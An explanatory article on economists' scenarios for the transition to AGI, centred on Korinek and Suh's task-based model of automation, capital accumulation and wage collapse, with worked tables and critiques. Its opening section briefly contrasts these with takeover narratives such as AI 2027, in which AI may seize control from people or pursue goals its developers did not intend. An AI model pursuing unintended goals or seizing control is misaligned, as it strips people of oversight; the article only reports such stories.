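# Economists' scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence

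## What are economists' AGI scenarios, and how do they differ from takeover stories?

Economists' scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are sets of possible futures in which machines do a growing share of the work that people do now. To produce each set, economists take one mathematical model of the economy, change a few assumptions, such as how soon machines can perform every task, and calculate the effects on output, wages, employment and the division of income between workers and owners. The best-known set is in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which defines AGI as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. Other economists often include only cognitive tasks. The difference matters because people would still be paid for any physical work that machines could not do.

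Takeover stories describe the same transition through characters and events. In AI 2027, a narrative that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI speeds up its own improvement within a few years and may seize control from people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, places AI 2027 among "world building exercises" outside traditional economics. But Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, list it alongside several growth models as a benchmark for their most extreme scenario.

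In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, one representative household supplies labour and capital and "makes no interesting economic decisions", a representative firm maximises profit, and the range of tasks machines can do grows at a rate set in advance. To see what happens if full automation takes five years instead of twenty, Korinek and Suh change the assumed spread of task difficulty and run the model again. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in wages comes from that one change. An author can't vary a takeover story this way, because changing one event means reinventing whatever came after it. But a takeover story can include a company that hides a result or an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, which the model's equations do not represent.

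A scenario is also weaker than a forecast because it is conditional: if AI can do these tasks by this date, and firms adopt it at this pace, then output and wages follow this path. A forecast has no such conditions and usually comes with a probability, so later events can count for or against it. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and neither do Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature. One exception is *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which gives each of three scenarios a probability above 10 percent. These are loose bounds, since any one of the scenarios could still have a probability of 75 percent.

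Scenarios without probabilities have a practical use. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, argues that governments and firms can use a set of scenarios to look for policies that hold up reasonably well in several futures, instead of relying on one prediction. However, a reader cannot tell from the set itself how seriously to take the scenarios at either end. Economists who reviewed a draft of the 2026 model disagreed about this, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to that paper. Some thought the most extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one already understated what the data show.

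### The economic ideas the models share

Nearly all of these models break production into tasks. Anthropic's companion piece gives the example of a nurse, whose day includes checking on patients, drawing blood, charting vital signs, and ordering supplies. AI might order the supplies by itself and help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but play no part in bathing patients. A job can therefore survive the loss of several of its tasks, so economists learn rather little from counting "jobs that AI can do".

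Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller pieces, which they call atomistic tasks. Teaching economics, for example, consists of recalling theories, preparing slides, reading the expressions on students' faces and many other such tasks. They assume that the set of atomistic tasks never changes, so a new occupation such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines tasks that people performed long before. This matters because machines can eventually perform every task if the set is fixed and includes a hardest task, whereas technology that keeps creating really new tasks may keep creating work for people.

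Two inputs perform the tasks. Labour is people's work, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings and computers, including the chips that run AI. In a café, an automatic coffee machine and a barista are substitutes, because either can make the coffee. Coffee-making and table service are complements, because a machine that pours a thousand cups an hour adds little if the waiters can carry only a hundred. The waiters are then the bottleneck, and an extra hour of their time is worth more than it was before the machine arrived.

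Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far buyers shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. When it is below one, the two things are complements. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of tasks done by people cuts their relative quantity by only about 5 percent, so buyers spend a larger share of their money on them. Estimates in the literature range from below one to above one, so 0.5 is a judgement, and much of the disagreement about AI's effects comes from different choices of numbers like this.

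The whole economy then fits into one line. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes industrial-age production as

Y = A F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and F is the rule for combining them. The remaining letter, A, stands for technology. Its growth is what economists call growth in total factor productivity (TFP): the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain.

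Before the Industrial Revolution, land took the place of K. Its supply was fixed, while population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence, so land was valuable and an additional worker was worth little. With industrialization, people could multiply machines, labour became the scarce input, and output and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. For the age of AGI, Korinek replaces L with L + M, where M stands for AI computing power and robots. Adding M to L means that one more machine does exactly what one more worker does, and factories can build machines much faster than families can raise workers. Perfect substitution is a simplification, and several later models relax it.

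Capital accumulation, the growth of K (and M) through saving and investment, is the main reason automation does not have to lower pay. As long as people still do some tasks that machines cannot, a larger stock of machines makes those tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, currently about 60 percent in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital. The labour share can fall without pay falling. If output doubles while the share drops from 60 to 45 percent, total pay rises by half. But if output grows tenfold and the share drops from 60 to 5 percent, total pay falls by a sixth.

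### From Zeira's model to the papers of 2026

The line of models starts with Joseph Zeira in 1998. In the simplified form that Aghion, Jones and Jones present in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter from 2019, labour performs a task until someone automates it, after which one unit of capital can replace one unit of labour. Output then becomes

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where α is the weight of the automated tasks. Capital's share of income equals α, and output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 percent, a rise in α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year.

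That result doesn't fit the twentieth century well, when automation continued while growth rates and income shares stayed roughly constant. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that research creates new tasks for people about as fast as it automates old ones, so the automated fraction can hold steady. Aghion and colleagues instead treated tasks as complements and drew on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. In their worked example, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year, and capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third. Labour keeps about two thirds of income while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks, because the tasks people still do are the "weak links" that limit total output.

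Economists could base these models on two centuries of automation, but they had no experience of the last task being automated. Korinek's work addresses that case. His IMF article compared a business-as-usual future with two others, in which AGI arrives after twenty years and after five. Korinek and Suh published the full model in 2024 and added a fourth scenario, in which a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. The model takes the dates of five and twenty years as given. They are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton guessed in May 2023.

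Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tried to derive the timing instead. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these raise the share of tasks that AI can do, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computing power full automation requires and how costly it is to expand capital quickly. The model also simplifies by assuming that a benevolent planner decides all saving and investment, and by leaving out the supply of training data.

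In 2026 the subject spread beyond a few specialists. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen analyses. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in its introduction that the editors asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to reason from there, so the volume is a poor guide to whether such AI will arrive. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford fitted a task-based model to past data and used it to make projections. They attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

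In September the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper by Korinek and colleagues. It covers only cognitive work and only the years to 2030. It also includes unemployment, which cannot arise in Korinek and Suh's earlier basic model because the household can always find work at some wage. In the newer model, displaced office workers have to search for jobs in other occupations, which takes time.

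### Three recurring worlds

Most of the futures in these papers resemble one of three worlds, or a mixture of them.

In a world of slow adoption, growth stays near its historical pace and people keep most of their work. This could happen in two different ways. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case assumes that human tasks have no upper limit of difficulty, so machines always leave some undone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects no large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, however good AI becomes at other tasks. The time a technology takes to spread into actual use, known as diffusion, can add further delay.

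Abundance means that output grows far faster than it ever has, regardless of who receives it. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages can rise rapidly along with output even as the labour share falls towards zero.

In a wage collapse, labour is no longer scarce and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh's two AGI cases combine this with abundance, so the same simulation can look very good or very bad depending on whether one looks at output or wages. Restrepo's chapter for the NBER volume reaches a related result, in which wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, then stop rising while the economy continues to grow.

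| Scenario set | Publisher, and where the authors work | Horizon | Slow adoption | Abundance | Wage collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, three scenarios | IMF; University of Virginia | AGI after 5 or 20 years, or not in view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Korinek and Suh, four scenarios | NBER; University of Virginia | AGI after 5 or 20 years in two cases | Yes | Yes | Yes; temporary in the fourth case |
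| *GATE*, user-made scenarios | Epoch AI, a research group | Depends on the user's assumptions | Possible | Possible | Wages are not a headline result |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | Anthropic Institute; Anthropic and universities | 2026 to 2030 | Yes | In the extreme scenario | No; average wages rise |

Korinek wrote or co-wrote three of the four sets of scenarios, so their similarity is weak evidence that economists working separately would reach the same picture. He also now works for Anthropic, which sells AI, as its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). His co-author Peter McCrory is also an Anthropic economist, according to Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Their paper includes the usual notice that its views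 are the authors' own.

The affiliation with an AI company, which might be expected to favour dramatic results, probably matters most in the choice of which scenarios to headline. It matters less for the results themselves, since the equations are public and anyone can put other numbers into the online version. More than one outside reviewer said the scenarios may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

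## Why might automation raise wages at first and then make them collapse?

Automation makes an economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks people still do. It also leaves the same number of workers with fewer tasks to share, which pushes wages down. In Korinek and Suh's model, the first effect is stronger while machines can do few tasks, but the second becomes stronger well before machines can do everything. Wages therefore rise and then fall, unless people build machines fast enough to delay or prevent the fall.

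### Ranking tasks by the computation they need

Korinek and Suh assume that every new job is a mixture of old atomistic tasks, so a machine that can perform all of those tasks can do the new job as soon as it exists. One weakness of this argument is that it keeps the proportions of the tasks fixed, when new jobs could change how much of each task the economy needs. If the jobs of 2040 rely heavily on the few tasks that machines still do badly, the share of work left for people could hold steady for a while even though no atomistic task is new. But if there is a hardest task, this can only delay the collapse in wages, because once machines can do every task, no mixture leaves anything for people alone.

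The model ranks tasks by complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform each task, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip). This ranking differs a lot from how hard people find the tasks. For example, walking across uneven ground takes a machine far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. The baseline model covers cognitive tasks, but Korinek and Suh think computation also limits the automation of physical ones.

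The automation frontier is the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. It advances at a constant percentage rate, much as chip performance has doubled about every two years for sixty years. A unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally good at every task below the frontier, and capital is useless above it. This is a strong simplification, and an odd one for a model built around computation, because a task that needs a million times more computation than another costs no more to automate once the frontier has passed it. In practice, the hardest tasks would probably stay expensive to automate for some time after machines could first do them, which would slow everything that follows.

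Wages depend on the share of tasks below the frontier, which Korinek and Suh call Φ (phi). The same steady advance of the frontier can produce very different paths for Φ, depending on how human work is spread over easy and hard tasks. If there is a hardest task, Φ reaches 100 percent on a definite date. If there is no hardest task, and hard tasks form the long thin tail that Korinek and Suh assume, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year, so Φ never reaches 100 percent.

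### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose first that the stock of capital, K, and the number of workers, L, do not change. Firms spread machines evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the rest, because an uneven spread would create needless bottlenecks. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labour. The production function is then

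Y = A [Φ (K/Φ)^p + (1−Φ) (L/(1−Φ))^p]^(1/p)

where p stands for 1 − 1/σ, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 in their simulations, which makes p equal to −1 and shrinks the formula to

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

This works like the average speed of a journey. Imagine that a car covers the fraction Φ of the distance at speed K/Φ and a walker covers the rest at speed L/(1−Φ). Output is A times the average speed of the whole trip. A faster car hardly helps if most of the time goes on the walk, so one more worker is worth more than one more machine as long as the walk is the slow part. That is the case while L/(1−Φ) is smaller than K/Φ, or, after rearranging, while

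Φ < K/(K+L)

Below this threshold, labour is scarce. Firms pay more for a unit of labour than for a unit of capital, and people work only on tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh think this describes the past two hundred years.

Above the threshold there are too many workers for the human tasks that remain. If all of them stayed in those tasks, the wage would drop below the return to capital, and firms would find it cheaper to use people than machines for some automated tasks as well. They therefore hire people for those tasks until a unit of labour and a unit of capital earn the same. Output becomes

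Y = A (K + L)

and the wage and the return to capital both equal A. This is the wage collapse. The wage is in units of output, so the fall is a real loss of purchasing power.

The threshold, K/(K+L), depends only on the amounts of capital and labour, not on the elasticity σ. Once Φ passes it, labour is no longer scarce, even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. The collapse also doesn't require AGI. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, K is 4.6 and L is 1, so the threshold is 82.1 percent. At that point nearly 18 percent of tasks still require people, but a person earns no more than a unit of capital.

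### A worked example with a fixed stock of machines

Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and start the economy with machines able to do 60.8 percent of tasks, which gives workers about 66 percent of income. With σ at 0.5 and L at 1, the wage is

w = Y² (1−Φ)² / A

The table moves Φ and holds everything else at the calibrated values.

| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Labour share |
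|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 15.3 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 57.7% (highest wage) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 60.8% (starting point) | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82.1% (threshold) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

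Raising automation from its starting level to 80 percent increases output by 31 percent and cuts the wage by 56 percent. Capital income rises by more than the full increase in output, and the return on capital nearly triples.

Automating another task has two opposing effects on wages. The productivity effect raises them. Capital is more plentiful in automated tasks than workers are in human ones, so automating another task increases output. Because the tasks are complements, higher output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The displacement effect lowers wages, because workers from the newly automated task move into the remaining ones, where each additional worker adds less to output.

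At 30 percent automation, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the wage by about 5.0 percent through the productivity effect and lowers it by about 2.9 percent through displacement. At the starting point the figures are 4.4 and 5.1 percent, and at 80 percent automation they are 0.6 and 10 percent. Displacement grows because each percentage point is a larger share of the tasks left for people. The productivity effect shrinks because the same machines have to cover more tasks. It reaches zero at the threshold, and automating the last 18 percent of tasks adds nothing to output until someone builds more machines.

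With capital held fixed, the wage in the calibrated model peaks at 57.7 percent automation, slightly below the starting level. Automation without new capital would therefore already be lowering pay, and wages can grow only because saving keeps adding machines. Korinek and Suh chose the starting level to reproduce the labour share, and nobody has measured what share of atomistic tasks machines can do, so this result isn't evidence that real economies have passed their peak.

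How much automation raises output also depends on the amount of capital. In another of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, going from no automation to full automation doubles output if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, but multiplies it by eleven if there is ten times as much capital as labour. They combine that second case with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.2, which makes tasks much stronger complements. The wage then climbs to almost seven times its initial level by the time machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, and loses about 85 percent of its value before they can do 91 percent. Strong complementarity makes human tasks extremely valuable while wages are rising, but it also makes the later fall steep, and someone who looked only at past wages would have little reason to expect that fall.

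The collapse is in wages, which are only part of anyone's income in the baseline model. The representative household also owns all the capital, so its total income rises in every row of the table. In a real economy, many people own little besides their ability to work, so the same fall in wages would make them poorer while output grew.

### The race between automation and capital accumulation

Once the stock of machines can grow, the threshold K/(K+L) rises, and people who do what machines cannot become more valuable. Meanwhile, automation pushes Φ up towards the threshold. Korinek and Suh derive the savings rate at which these two forces would cancel out and the wage would stay constant. That rate is higher when automation is faster, many tasks lie just at the frontier, the existing capital stock is large relative to output, and the displacement effect exceeds the productivity effect by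 a wider margin.

In the worked example, ignoring wear and tear, a country at the starting point needs net investment of 2.1 percent of a year's output to keep wages from falling when it automates another percentage point of its tasks. With the same stock of machines, it needs 6.1 percent when 70 percent of tasks are automated and 10 percent when 80 percent are. A country that automated two percentage points a year would therefore have to invest about 4 percent of its output in additional machines at first, and about 20 percent at 80 percent automation.

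In their Proposition 5, Korinek and Suh show how far saving can help by placing the wage between two bounds. The lower bound is the wage if nobody adds any capital, as in the table. The upper bound is the wage if capital adjusts instantly whenever automation makes it more profitable. People then keep investing until the return only just covers depreciation, at 10 percent a year, and their impatience to consume, at 4 percent. The actual wage lies between these bounds if households plan ahead in the standard way and do not begin with too much capital, whatever their exact preferences.

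The upper bound is easiest to understand through what economists call the factor price frontier, the list of all combinations of wage (w) and return to capital (R) that a given technology allows. With σ at 0.5, and as long as labour is scarce, it is

Φ √R + (1−Φ) √w = √A

The right-hand side is fixed, so if investment pushes R down, w has to rise. With R at its minimum of 0.14, the wage is 1.50 at the starting point, 4.16 at 80 percent automation, 13.7 at 90 percent and roughly 1,130 at 99 percent. The wage has to rise this much because its weight in the equation, 1−Φ, becomes very small. At 99 percent automation, the entire workforce is concentrated on the remaining 1 percent of tasks, a huge stock of machines depends on those tasks, and an additional worker relieves the only bottleneck in the economy.

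At 100 percent automation, the wage term disappears. R now stays at A however much people invest, rather than falling to 0.14, because scarce labour no longer limits the usefulness of another machine. An additional worker adds as much output as an additional unit of capital, so the upper bound on the wage drops in one step from an arbitrarily high number to 0.5.

Actual wages would not follow the upper bound to that point, because that would take a capital stock of 89 at 90 percent automation and about 8,900 at 99 percent, compared with 4.6 at the start. If there is a hardest task and the frontier reaches it on a definite date, the share of tasks left to humans falls to zero while the capital stock is still finite, so Φ must pass K/(K+L) before full automation. More saving can raise wages and postpone the collapse, but no savings rate prevents it.

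While labour is scarce in the model, each additional machine is worth less than the previous one, because there are too few people to do the complementary tasks. Once labour is no longer scarce and wages have collapsed, this decline stops. Investment stays profitable, so capital and output keep growing while the wage stays at A.

### How fast automation can go without a collapse

If there is no hardest task, labour may or may not stay scarce in the long run. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 gives the result for a constant rate of automation, meaning that machines take over the same percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Labour is scarce as long as the human share of tasks, 1−Φ, is larger than L/(K+L), where L is labour and K is capital. The human share shrinks at the rate of automation, while L/(K+L) shrinks at about the rate at which capital grows, once K is large. So labour stays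 scarce for ever only if capital grows at least as fast as the human share of tasks shrinks.

When machines do almost everything, capital grows at the rate

(A − ρ − δ) / η

where ρ is impatience (0.04), δ is depreciation (0.1), and η measures how strongly households prefer a smooth path of consumption to a steeply rising one (2). A unit of capital produces 0.5 a year. Subtracting impatience and depreciation leaves 0.36, and dividing by 2 gives 18 percent a year. If machines take over the remaining human tasks faster than that, wages collapse.

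A second threshold lies at half that rate, 9 percent. Below it, capital is abundant and wages are limited by the pace of automation. The highest wage that any amount of capital could support is A/(1−Φ)², so when the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, this ceiling rises by 2 percent. Faster automation therefore means faster wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, people cannot build machines quickly enough to make full use of automation, so faster automation slows wage growth.

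| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run output growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 5.8 years | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 4.6 years | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | none; the wage falls to A | 18% |

The March 2024 text says wages grow permanently if the tail of complex tasks is sufficiently thick. In the NBER version of the abstract, Korinek and Suh write that automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly". The second description is better because a thicker tail and a slower frontier both slow automation, and only the rate of automation matters for the result.

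The March 2024 text also almost certainly contains a mistake. For automation rates between 9 and 18 percent, it gives a labour share that converges to one, which would mean that workers eventually receive all income. The share should converge to zero, because wages grow more slowly than output in this range. At a rate of 12 percent, ten years of long-run growth multiply wages by 3.3 and output by 6.0, which cuts the labour share by 45 percent, and the share keeps falling after that. The formula for slower automation gives a long-run labour share of 57 percent at a rate of 1 percent, 29 percent at 5 percent and zero at 9 percent, so a jump to one just above 9 percent would make no sense. The proof in the paper's appendix even has capital's share approaching one under the same condition. The results for wages are unaffected.

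In *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray also show that wages can rise indefinitely while labour's share of income vanishes. Saving drives automation in their model, whereas in Korinek and Suh's, technology advances by itself and saving protects wages from it. People can accumulate claims on machines without limit but cannot copy themselves, so production gradually shifts towards machines as capital accumulates. The 9 percent row above shows the same combination, with wages growing faster than at any other rate of automation and workers ending up with a negligible part of total income.

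The existence of a speed limit is more robust than the 18 percent figure. That figure comes from a long-run calculation in which households save 56 percent of output, whereas the economy at the starting point needs only about a quarter of output to replace worn-out machines and grow by 2 percent a year. The figure also depends heavily on A. Korinek and Suh describe their value of 0.5 as standard, but in this model A is also what a unit of capital would earn in an economy where machines do everything, and there are no data on that. An economy with A at 0.3, an initial automated share of 47 percent and a capital stock of 1.5 has the same labour share, return to capital and ratio of capital to output as theirs, but its wages collapse once automation exceeds 8 percent a year.

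*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds augmentation, meaning AI that makes people more productive in the tasks they keep, as another force that could sustain labour income. In that model, labour income can survive even as the automated share approaches 100 percent, if augmentation or capital growth is strong enough to offset the shrinking set of human tasks. Korinek and Suh leave augmentation out. It would help less in their setting than one might expect because tasks are complements, so workers who get through the remaining human tasks faster also make those tasks less scarce. With σ at 0.5 and capital fixed, making every worker 1 percent more productive in the human tasks raises the wage by about 0.3 percent at the starting point. Once the labour share has dropped below one half, as it has at 70 percent automation, the same improvement lowers the wage.

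## What happens in Korinek and Suh's four scenarios, and which assumptions decide it?

Korinek and Suh start all four simulations from the calibrated economy in the worked example, with 60.8 percent of tasks automated and a wage of 1.40. The scenarios differ only in how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

| Scenario | How the human share of tasks shrinks | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
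| Business as usual | By 1 percent of what remains each year, for ever | Rise for ever | Grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | By about 2 percentage points a year, reaching zero in year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth climbs to 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | By about 8 percentage points a year, reaching zero in year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years | Growth climbs to 18 percent a year, but sooner |
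| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, then slowly along an endless tail | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 | Grows fast, then more slowly once labour is scarce again |

In the business-as-usual scenario, wages grow a little more slowly than output, so the labour share declines. Korinek and Suh describe this decline as small, which is true only for the first few decades. In their calibration, steady growth of 2 percent requires a return to capital of 0.18. At that return, the labour share falls to just under 60 percent after 25 years and eventually approaches 40 percent. Their formula gives a long-run share of 57 percent, but it assumes that households keep saving 56 percent of output, which they would have little reason to do when growth is this slow.

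In both AGI scenarios, the wage ends at 0.50, 64 percent below where it started, while output doubles roughly every four years. The wage collapses when labour stops being scarce. Without new machines, this would happen after about 11 years in the baseline scenario and 2.7 years in the aggressive one. Saving adds machines, which keeps labour scarce until after year 14 in the baseline scenario but for only a few extra months in the aggressive one.

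In the bout-of-automation scenario, the first burst might automate most cognitive jobs, while difficulty, law or custom protects the remaining tasks. Wages collapse about as early as in the aggressive scenario. Capital then keeps growing while machines take over few new tasks, so labour eventually becomes scarce again. How long this takes depends on how much work is left to people. The capital stock has to exceed 9 if people keep 10 percent of tasks, 19 if they keep 5 percent, and 99 if they keep 1 percent. Capital that starts at 4.6 and grows by 18 percent a year reaches these levels in roughly 4, 8 and 17 years. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and growth returns to 2 percent, the wage would then be about 10.6, more than seven times the starting wage, although workers would first have spent years on about a third of their former pay.

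The two AGI dates rest on Geoffrey Hinton's guess of 5 to 20 years, which Korinek reports he made "without much confidence". According to *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024), Hinton gave that range a probability of about 0.5 in April 2024, leaving about the same probability that AGI arrives earlier, later or never. A year later, Hinton's range was 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*.

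Hinton was talking about AI becoming more intelligent than people, which is not the same as machines doing all work. Korinek expects robots that can do any human task to take longer than five years. If AI masters cognitive work within five years but physical work much later, the "bout of automation" scenario is probably a better guide than the aggressive one.

### Minerals, reserved jobs and unequal workers

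Korinek and Suh extend the basic model with an input that nobody can multiply, such as minerals. Chips and chip factories don't count, because firms can build more of them, but the rare earths inside the chips do. If minerals receive 10 percent of income, production becomes

Y = A X^0.9 M^0.1

where X is the combined output of all tasks and M is the fixed quantity of minerals. As machines multiply, each has fewer minerals to work with and earns less. Once the return to capital has fallen to its minimum of 0.14, people stop adding machines. Automation continues, however, so even at a slow pace it eventually makes labour abundant. Growth stops and the wage settles at 0.14, compared with 0.50 in the AGI scenarios. Business as usual then ends in a wage collapse too.

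In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. These dates are hard to reconcile with their main calibration. At that calibration's automation rate of 1 percent a year, machines would do 69.5 percent of tasks after 25 years, and labour would still be scarce unless the capital stock had fallen from 4.6 to 2.3. The simulation probably uses faster automation or other starting values. Mineral scarcity also has little effect when minerals receive only 10 percent of income, because capital has to grow about a thousandfold before the scarcity halves the return on capital. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, likewise judges the effect weak under present conditions, because natural resources receive a small share of output. The stagnation result therefore describes the very long run better than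 the next few decades.

Societies can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the model, a reserved task protects wages in the same way as a task that machines cannot do. A permanent reserve of 10 percent of tasks would eventually lift the wage to 13.7 and then hold it there, because no further automation would raise productivity. But the reserve might not last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people, and a sufficiently good robot priest might pass for a human one.

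A government could instead slow automation everywhere. To get the fastest long-run wage growth in the baseline AGI scenario, it would let automation run freely until year 14 and then allow machines to take over only 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages would then keep growing exponentially. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Growth approaches 18 percent a year with or without the slowdown, but with it, growth rises so gradually that output falls further and further behind.

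So far every worker has been able to do every task. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform, so automation makes the less skilled replaceable first. Suppose that machines can do 90 percent of tasks and only a fifth of workers can do the rest. With the capital stock still at 4.6, each of these skilled workers earns about 3.1 and each of the others about 0.35. The lower wage is below A, or 0.50, which is the wage Korinek and Suh give for replaceable workers. It is lower because these workers compete with machines, and the return on machines is below A while the most skilled workers are scarce. Most people could therefore be worse off than if wages had collapsed for everyone. If the tail of complex tasks is endless and automation continues along it, the highly paid group shrinks towards zero while its wages keep rising.

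The last extension drops the basic model's assumption that firms can move capital freely between automated tasks. If capital is specific to its task, people keep doing newly automatable work until firms build the computing power to replace them. That computing power at first earns as much as the workers it replaces, so all investment goes into it, and wages fall as it accumulates. Once it has replaced people in all the newly automated tasks, wages start to rise again and its return falls to that of ordinary capital. A shortage of chips would therefore delay the fall in wages but not prevent it.

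### Which assumptions produce the collapse

Human work has a maximum difficulty in the AGI scenarios but not in business as usual, which seems to be the main difference between them. Korinek and Suh justify the maximum on the grounds that a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. They add that without a maximum, the endless tail of harder tasks could consist of ones that society chooses not to automate. Automation is also faster in the AGI scenarios. In the first year, five times as many tasks are automated in the baseline AGI scenario as in business as usual, and twenty times as many in the aggressive one.

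It would be fairer to compare business as usual with a world in which machines reach the hardest task after 100 years, because automation starts at the same pace in both. After 25 years, people in that world would do 29.4 percent of tasks, compared with 30.5 percent under business as usual. For the next few decades, the pace of automation matters much more than whether a hardest task exists.

New tasks could slow the loss of human work. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) explains why such tasks might keep pace with automation. As automation makes labour cheaper, companies have less reason to automate further and more reason to create tasks in which people have an advantage. But even in this model, machines take over everything if capital is cheap enough relative to wages. It is also unclear why people would have the advantage in new tasks if AGI could learn them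 just as quickly.

The size of the wage collapse depends heavily on the convention that one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour in every automated task. Trammell finds that almost any model of full automation gives much higher output and a much lower labour share, but that wages could rise or fall. He calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of a low final wage "misguided", because other equally reasonable ways to extend today's production function to full automation give very different wages.

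The collapse in wages and the 18 percent growth both depend on machines being cheap replacements for people. Suppose the model is changed so that replacing a worker takes ten units of capital instead of one in the 39.2 percent of tasks that people still do at the start. If machines suddenly became able to do all these tasks, firms would not use them, because ten units of capital cost about 1.60 and a worker costs 1.40. Firms would automate only after more capital had accumulated, and the wage would then settle at about 1.47, slightly above its starting level. Growth would be well below 1 percent a year, because the return to capital would be about 0.15, barely enough to make saving worthwhile.

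Wages could also fall for a reason the model leaves out. Trammell considers an economy in which some capital, such as robots, works alone, and some consists of tools that make people more productive. If technology improves robots much faster than tools, investors move their money into robots, leaving people with less equipment to work with.

Economists also disagree about whether today's labour share is above or below the level that maximises wages for a given amount of capital per worker. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, it starts slightly below that level. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. They also attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. If they are right,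 wages could rise for longer than in the baseline AGI scenario, but they would still fall once machines could do everything cheaply.

The pace of automation in the model also doesn't depend on its cost or rewards. In practice, companies have more reason to automate when labour is expensive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a related mechanism, in which AI learns tasks from the data that production generates. When tasks are complements, the economy produces more of what people still do. This can help wages at first, but it also generates the data from which AI learns those tasks, and long-run wages stagnate. This mechanism is a serious problem for the business-as-usual scenario, where wages grow forever because machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, however valuable those tasks become. After wages collapse, by contrast, nobody profits from automating another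 task until capital growth makes labour scarce again.

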